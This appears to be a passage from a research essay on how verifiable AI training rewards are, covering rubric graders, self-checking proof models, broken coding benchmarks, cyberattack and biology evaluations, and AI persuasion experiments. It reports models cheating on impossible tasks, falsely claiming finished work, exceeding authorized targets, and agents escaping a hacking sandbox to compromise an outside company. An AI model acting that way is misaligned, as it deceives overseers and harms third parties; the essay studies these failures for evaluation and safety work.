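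Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the model had newly earned credit for and calculated what share, by weight, the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

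The most common error, a third of the 53,447 wrong credits, was giving credit for half of a two-part criterion. In the clot example, the grader might pass an answer that lists the danger signs but leaves out the ambulance. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same.

A stronger grader did not solve the problem of padding. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Its HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is for including something,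 so the gains that Gunjal and colleagues measured could partly reflect the same padding.

These judges are language models too, and each setting had only one training run. But automated judges often favor long answers, so a preference for the shorter ones is fairly persuasive.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, earns reward less reliably. A random part of a lopsided rubric is still lopsided on average, so this should help more with templates than with padding. Developers can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This measure requires no outside judge, and it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's scores.

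### Graders that reason before they score

In Yin and colleagues' experiment, reward models worked better than verifiers for training conversation. But a standard reward model scores an answer without giving reasons, while a grader can write an analysis before giving a score. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a grader of this kind for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which have no final answer to compare with a key.

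DeepSeek's grader receives a problem, a proof and a general rubric. It lists the faults it finds, then gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. To train it, DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. If the mathematicians' score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided its answer follows the required format.

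Under this reward, a grader that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns full marks even if the fault it names does not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, the reviewer, to judge whether the faults are real and whether they justify the score.

The grader's reward is multiplied by the reviewer's mark, so the grader now gets a lower reward when it invents a fault. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the reviewer also measured that quality, so the rise may overstate the improvement.

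A reasoning grader can also check the same answer several times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has a grader read each proof eight times and passes the proof only if all eight readings accept it. Suppose one reading catches a subtle error 40% of the time. Eight independent readings would then all miss it only 0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7% of the time. But if one reading wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, eight independent readings would reject 34% of sound proofs. The readings also come from one model and may miss the same errors, in which case extra readings add little. The system scored 82.1 on a version of F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5.

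### Models that check their own proofs

DeepSeek also wanted the model that writes proofs to judge them honestly. At first it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had the model write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and set the reward to

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is the reviewer's mark for the assessment. The table gives the reward when m is 1.

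| Proof | Grader's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor gaps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that admits a flaw in its proof scores higher than one that claims the flawed proof is correct, but it scores much higher if it fixes the flaw before submitting. The scheme depends on the grader, because if the grader misses a flaw, both the proof and the model's false assessment of it get full marks.

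As the model improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each new proof and had the reviewer confirm the faults it flagged. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with those of experts.

Mathematicians judged the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, since the system began each problem with 64 proofs and 4,096 analyses (64 per proof), then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The experiment showed that a model can learn to write good proofs without an answer key or a formal checker. Newer systems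 have gone well beyond competition problems.

In related work, researchers train a model to convince a weaker checker. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this made the model's reasoning easier for people to check.

### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A developer can also divide a task and check the pieces. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader to label every step of a written proof as correct or incorrect, using labels that come partly from the formal proof checker Lean. In one example, steps 5 and 6 of a proof are wrong and the grader flags only step 6. It earns half marks for the steps, but 0.65 overall because it correctly rejects the proof as a whole. The step labels therefore identify the grader's mistake, which a score based only on its overall verdict would miss.

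Kim suggests that a model could divide its own work while solving a problem. If a user describes a program in words and supplies no tests, the model can write tests from the description and then search for code that passes them. This allows strict checks on parts of the task, even though the whole can still be checked only loosely.

These checks are only as good as the model that writes them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model can write a specification so weak that almost any program satisfies it. *Veritas* found the opposite fault on the τ²-bench benchmark. When its verifier-writing system was given more evidence and rules but no principles for using them, the system wrote worse verifiers because it added checks that rejected correct solutions. *Veritas* has not yet tested whether training on its verifiers improves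 models.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that splitting up a judgment may fail to produce a sound overall judgment when the pieces of evidence share assumptions. For example, five studies that rely on the same faulty measurement could each pass a careful check, and a reader who treated them as independent would be far too confident in their conclusion.

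### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers can eventually be checked against what happens, such as whether a forecast comes true or a patient recovers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* proposes a reward based on such outcomes, which it calls a reality-settled reward, but the support it cites is for other methods, such as proof checkers and training a model against its checker.

Open-ended work can be scored by acting on an attempt and measuring the result. A model can't raise its score by flattering a grader, but the measurements are slow and noisy. If one way of advising patients raised their recovery rate from 50% to 55%, a trial would need about 1,600 patients for each kind of advice to detect the difference reliably. A patient can also follow only one piece of advice at a time, and bad advice does harm. Forecasting is more practical because a developer can use questions about events that took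 place after the model's training text ends. Even then, one event gives little evidence of whether a forecast of 70% was better than one of 60%.

### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

Automated tests, the standard these methods try to approach, have serious faults of their own. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark of 500 real bugs that METR used in its study of maintainers. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of those 138 had material flaws in the tests or the problem description.

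In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a function's exact name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, while its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

The audit covered only the problems that were hard for o3, so its 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of those were solvable, an honest model could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the release notes.

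OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Software agents supervised by humans counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered letting incomplete fixes pass the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. That is roughly compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

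The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests and lucky guesses could explain some of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

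Both benchmarks were public and widely used, yet finding their faults still took large teams of engineers. Training environments are unlikely to get as much scrutiny, and a faulty test there also changes what the model learns.

### Cheating and what a score means

Reward hacking also makes a model's abilities hard to measure, as METR (2026) found in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test setup or uses a forbidden strategy, such as getting at hidden tests or answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating among the public models that METR had evaluated with the same standard software.

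| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating attempts are scored. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success rewards the wrong skill. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

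Impossible tasks give a cleaner measure of the tendency to cheat, because no honest attempt can pass. Developers report such tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Bowkis and colleagues, citing the companies' cards, report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. These rates measure different behavior, so they can't be used to rank the two models.

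Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate as 37.5%, or 20.0% when the instructions told it not to cheat. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

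OpenAI has reported a larger improvement on a related test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. METR had raised a similar concern that a sharp fall in visible misbehavior could also mean a model has become better at avoiding detection.

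### How much of the gap closes

The methods narrow the gap much more for proofs than for advice. A flawed proof usually has a fault at a particular step that another reader can confirm. This allowed DeepSeek to train a grader, check whether the faults it flagged were real, and produce proofs that mathematicians accepted. Much professional work has some faults of this kind, such as a citation in a legal brief to a case that does not exist. But an answer can also be too long, or give too little weight to the most important fact, without containing a false sentence.

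For medical advice, whether training appears to improve the answers depends on the judge. Rubrics raised HealthBench scores by 12 points over a plain grader, but in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, judges without a rubric preferred the answers from before training. The strong grader cut the loss of overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95. Frontier models will probably keep improving as graders, so they should give credit wrongly less often. Combining methods may also help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which using verifiers for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

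Criteria missing from the rubric are a harder problem, because even a perfect grader would not check for them. Experts would have to keep reading the model's answers during training and add penalties for new faults, which would bring back some of the human labor that verifiers removed.

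## How checkable cyberattack, biology and persuasion are

Success at several skills that matter for misuse can be checked without a rubric. A break-in changes the state of a computer, and a fundraising appeal brings in a countable sum. Producing a virus also has a definite result, but it takes days or weeks and trained people. The table shows how verifiable parts of these three domains are, with rough times.

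| Skill | What decides success | Time to a verdict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a practice computer | Whether the intruder reached protected data | Seconds after the attempt | Shortcuts, and attempts that escape the practice system |
| Staying unnoticed by real defenders | Whether anyone detects the intrusion | Up to months | Defenders vary and adapt |
| Answering written biology questions | A stored answer | Seconds | Knowledge may not carry over to the laboratory |
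| Laboratory work in biology | A measurement of cells, DNA or virus | Days to weeks | Slow, physical and noisy |
| Changing an opinion in conversation | A survey before and after | About a quarter of an hour | People differ, and nobody can reset them |
| Changing an opinion for good | A later survey | Months | Effects fade |

### Break-ins that a program can confirm

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an organizer hides a piece of secret text, called a flag, in a part of a computer system that outsiders should not be able to reach. Anyone who submits the right text has presumably broken in. The organizer can run the challenge in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system, and reset it after each attempt. A laboratory training a model to break into computers would therefore have a ready supply of rewards.

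OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks of this type. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, each starting from a known software flaw. The model must write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. It passes only if it recovers a freshly generated flag, which it can't have memorized, and it gets no partial credit.

ExploitBench gives partial credit by dividing the route from a known browser flaw to full control into 16 milestones, and a program confirms each one. The model makes five attempts at each of 41 flaws. If one attempt reaches four milestones and another reaches three different ones, the model scores 7/16, or 44%, for that flaw. If any attempt gains full control, the model scores 100%. Partial credit provides the graded reward on Wei's list, which a single flag does not.

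These checks don't always establish which flaw a model exploited. On one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different one it recalled. The program correctly confirmed that Astra had gained control, but the task was meant to measure whether it could exploit the assigned flaw. Astra scored 100% on the benchmark, and OpenAI thinks earlier exposure to old flaws may have inflated the result. ExploitGym adds a language model that judges whether each successful attempt used the intended flaw. OpenAI added a similar check to SEC-bench Pro, whose public grader could not reliably trace a crash to its cause.

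Cyberattack practice is also safe only if the sandbox holds. In 2026, agents running ExploitGym escaped their sandbox and compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and held back one large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run.

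### Longer tasks and a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how quickly their hacking skills are growing. Like METR, it estimates a time horizon in hours of expert work, but it uses hacking challenges and an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above that trend.

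Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI estimated a task length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. At the faster rate, reaching 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite, would take about 26 months. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model on this suite when it came out, which would make the jump somewhat less surprising.

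Six tasks are too few to show how a model's reliability falls as tasks get longer. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the suite and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because the suite is now so easy for the newest models that the method can't produce a number without the limit.

A real intrusion combines many skills, whereas a single challenge tests one. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished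 in 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. If the 32 steps succeeded independently, raising the reliability of each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

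### OpenAI's Critical designation

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. No model had received that rating from OpenAI before. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

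OpenAI based the decision on benchmarks and on tests in which its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. A computer could confirm that the attack worked, but it took the experts to find that the test copy lacked some protections of the public version. Astra then took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

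Irregular, an outside security firm, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold's wording is compatible with both findings because "many" and "hardened" have no exact meaning. No program can decide whether a model has crossed such a threshold, so the designation depends on expert judgment, even though most of the evidence for it came from automatic checks.

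Success on practice systems is also weak evidence of real harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the skeptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The benchmarks may exaggerate the danger, but it is also possible that safeguards held or that attackers were slow to adopt the model.

### Special training or general coding skill

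Neither AISI nor OpenAI has published an experiment that separates the effect of training on attacks from the effect of better coding. The trends suggest that the gains in hacking come from general skill. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks that models complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Its estimate of the doubling time for hacking ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time, so the two rates are indistinguishable. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported Astra's advances in coding and cybersecurity together.

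The skills overlap enough to make this plausible. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading unfamiliar code, guessing what will break, and testing the guess, which is also how programmers fix bugs. But similar trends would appear if laboratories had increased training on coding and security at the same pace.

OpenAI has described security training that teaches Astra to refuse harmful requests and act safely while it works, using added environments built partly from records of real use. It may also have trained the model to find flaws, which is useful for defense too. If models learn to break into systems mainly through general coding, a developer can't keep a model from becoming good at break-ins simply by leaving capture-the-flag challenges out of its training.

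### Stealth

AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert, so an attack that sets off every alert can still get full marks. Stealth matters in real attacks, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* includes help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions in its definition of High, the level below Critical.

Irregular's tests of separate skills suggest that stealth lags behind other cyberattack skills. According to OpenAI, Astra succeeded in every attempt to find and exploit flaws and in every simulated network attack, but in only 52% of attempts to evade detection. Wei's rule predicts a gap in this direction, though the evasion tasks may simply have been harder.

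A developer can make stealth partly checkable by installing monitoring software in the sandbox and failing any attempt that sets it off. AISI plans simulated networks with monitoring and real-time incident response. This check is less reliable than a flag because it tests an attempt against only one simulated defender. A human analyst might notice an odd login and quietly watch the intruder for weeks before acting.

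### Biology on paper

OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical in biology and chemistry. High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical means it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people.

OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it tests for the High level with written questions about experiments that went wrong and know-how that scientists rarely write down. In the table, the expert benchmark is roughly the score that the top fifth of experts reach, except on the third test, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

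| Test | Astra | Astra, if refusals count as correct | Expert benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten know-how, 60 questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Questions like these are easy to check. On the virology test, the model must select every true statement from a list and no false ones. On a list of six, a blind guess would succeed about once in 64 tries. The scores are harder to interpret, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. On the third test, whether Astra beats the experts depends on whether a refusal counts as knowledge it withheld. OpenAI counts it that way as a precaution. It says laboratory studies might change its overall conclusion.

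### A trial at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of whether such knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

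Participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene-therapy research. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from assessed the results. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
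|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Access to AI did not improve the main outcome. It may have helped with growing cells, where participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The P-value is the chance of seeing an advantage for the AI group at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. The result for regular attenders is weaker evidence despite its lower P-value, because leaving out people who dropped out weakens random assignment's protection against bias.

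The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

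Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a modest disadvantage, no effect or a substantial benefit, but not with a fivefold gain. Participants with AI also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of participants reached the step with AI than without it.

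The participants' behavior suggests why good scores on written tests carried over so poorly. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembly. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but the materials were right about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like, and a beginner who has never seen them may not be able to describe them well enough to ask a useful question.

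AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found something very different. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Both studies can be right, because AISI's figure concerns writing the plan and the main result of Hong and colleagues concerns carrying it out. Writing plans is much closer to what models practice. Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks, so lab work may not be as strong a barrier as the trial suggests.

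The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Later models, greater familiarity with AI or tools designed for laboratory work could increase the benefit. Completion rates were also low, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### Finished experiments as answer keys

An experiment has to be run only once to provide an answer key for predictions. A developer can hide some of the measurements, ask a model to predict them, and score the predictions in seconds. OpenAI uses this method to test for Critical biological skills. Three of its four current tests use unpublished data from scientific collaborators, so a model can't have memorized the answers. The data come from research that posed little danger.

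Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold on all four tests, and on three it scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol or only modestly better. The table compares the two models on these three tests, along with two cybersecurity tests and a computational biology test by the nonprofit SecureBio. For the predictions, a higher score means closer agreement with the measurements. Where OpenAI also tested a version of Astra without refusal training, the table gives the better result.

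| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking 22 software components | 1 | 10 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Rebuilding published biological AI models, share of original performance | 69% | 83% |
| Predicting how well variants of a viral shell assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.30 | 0.40 |
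| Predicting laboratory results on virus entry into cells | 0.43 | 0.45 |

In this comparison, the gains were large in cybersecurity and in biology tasks that consist of programming, and mostly small in predicting the results of physical experiments. This is the order one would expect from Wei's rule, because work on a computer offers many more chances to practice. But points on different tests aren't equivalent, random error in laboratory measurements limits how accurate any prediction can be, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

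Ease of checking alone does not guarantee gains either. The answers to SecureBio's written test on human pathogens are easy to check, yet Astra scored 65.9% and Sol 66.5%. A developer can decline to train a skill it considers dangerous, even if the training would be cheap.

Two tests that OpenAI is retiring show how substitutes for laboratory experiments can fail. In one, the model designed DNA sequences and another AI model predicted how well they would work. OpenAI realized that a model might score better by imitating the predictor's mistakes. In the other, the model had to pick out the working protein from five candidates without being told how many worked. Some versions of the model learned the number from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". Astra itself scored zero on that test.

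### The wait for a laboratory result

A model that only predicts old results cannot try its own ideas and learn from what happens. That requires new experiments, which take time. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, a laboratory returned DNA sequences within a day, but growing cells through the required rounds took longer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which would take 28 years if each step had to wait a day for a laboratory.

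Laboratories can measure many things at once, but their results come slowly. One of OpenAI's tests draws on measurements of 6,100 protein variants, and a model could learn a good deal from one large batch like that. It would still get far fewer rounds of trial and error.

Automated laboratories could shorten the wait. Robots don't tire, and they would remove the handling errors that make beginners' experiments fail. OpenAI counts laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it is studying as it prepares for models that might reach Critical, and Hong and colleagues name tools that automate laboratory work as a reason their estimate may not last. But robots can't make cells grow much faster, so automation should help most where handling takes up most of the time. Experiments with dangerous organisms also need containment and oversight, which slow practice regardless of the technology.

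### Counting changed minds

Persuasion has no reference answer, because two speakers can win over the same listener with completely different arguments, and the best argument for one listener may annoy another. But researchers can measure persuasion's effect as a number within minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

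In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many more points the human persuaders moved people than the control chat did, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

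| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their results improved slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

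In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### Why the AI systems won

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and began almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also reduced the average number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

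Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The groups also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that making more claims caused the larger effect, but the experiment with the speed limit also suggests that it did. The number of accurate claims accounted for less of the variation, 75%. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and the sense that the partner had lied was 0.05.

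This makes it dangerous to train a model on persuasion. An attitude score would reward false claims about as well as true ones, so the model would learn to make many claims and would gain little by checking them. The verifier would encourage deception even though it measured persuasion correctly. A developer could add an automatic fact-checker, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used in their analysis, but a developer who wanted to mislead people would have no reason to.

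### Training on people's reactions

Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly for privacy and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuasion model. Such training would be affordable. At the study's rate of about £12 an hour, paying a listener for a 14-minute conversation costs about £2.80. The short training run by Yin and colleagues used 61,440 attempts, which would cost roughly £170,000 if each were a paid conversation. A run with as many attempts as R1-Zero would cost about £15 million. A company whose chatbot already talks to customers could use purchases or donations as rewards without paying listeners.

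A donation would be a noisier signal than a flag. The margin of error in the donation experiment implies that individual gifts varied by roughly 40 pence, almost three times the gap between the AI and the canvassers, so one gift is weak evidence of how good a conversation was. Karpathy's condition that a model can start again from the same point is also not met, because someone who has already heard an appeal can't hear it again as if it were new. A trainer would have to try different attempts on different people and average the results over many of them.

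Lasting effects, such as votes next year, would be much harder to train for than a donation today, because the signal comes much later and is much weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among respondents from the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

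### Whether persuasion breaks the pattern

These results count against the simplest version of the claim that open-ended skills lag. The researchers used ordinary commercial models, which they instructed to argue from information but did not train to persuade. Even at human speed, the AI tied with coached debaters, a high standard for a skill that is supposed to improve slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, so the skill has advanced.

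The evidence is less useful for judging whether persuasion improved as quickly as mathematics or programming, because there is no common scale for them. Much of the AI's lead also comes from writing quickly, which doesn't require good judgment. The listeners were strangers in paid online surveys, and a doctor or a friend may have a kind of influence that supplying facts quickly does not match.

Persuasion may also have received more training than it seems. RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, and a reply that readers find clear, informative and well argued is likely to be both preferred and persuasive. Legal advice can please readers just as much and still lead them to lose the case. If this explanation is right, persuasion is less likely to lag than open-ended skills where people's immediate reactions are a poor guide to quality.

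## Machine-learning research and the alignment problems that have a score

A program can check only some of the work of building an AI system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, from research, which means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Engineering results can often be measured. For example, a programmer who claims to have made training code faster can time both versions. Choosing what to study has no such test, partly because nobody sees the results of the experiments a researcher decided against.

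Some research also produces a numerical score once someone has set the goal. If the goal is a higher score on a benchmark, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) can propose methods, test them and keep the ones that raise the score. Researchers call this hill-climbing. Several alignment problems now have a score that agents can try to raise in this way.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

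Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. According to company posts quoted in PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview accelerates AI development with 52x code speedup*, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

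The human figure is the time needed to reach a modest target, so the test does not show how far an expert could get in a month. But Anthropic gave every model the same task, so the rise from 3 to 52 is a fair comparison between models, unless the newer ones had learned published tricks for this kind of code.

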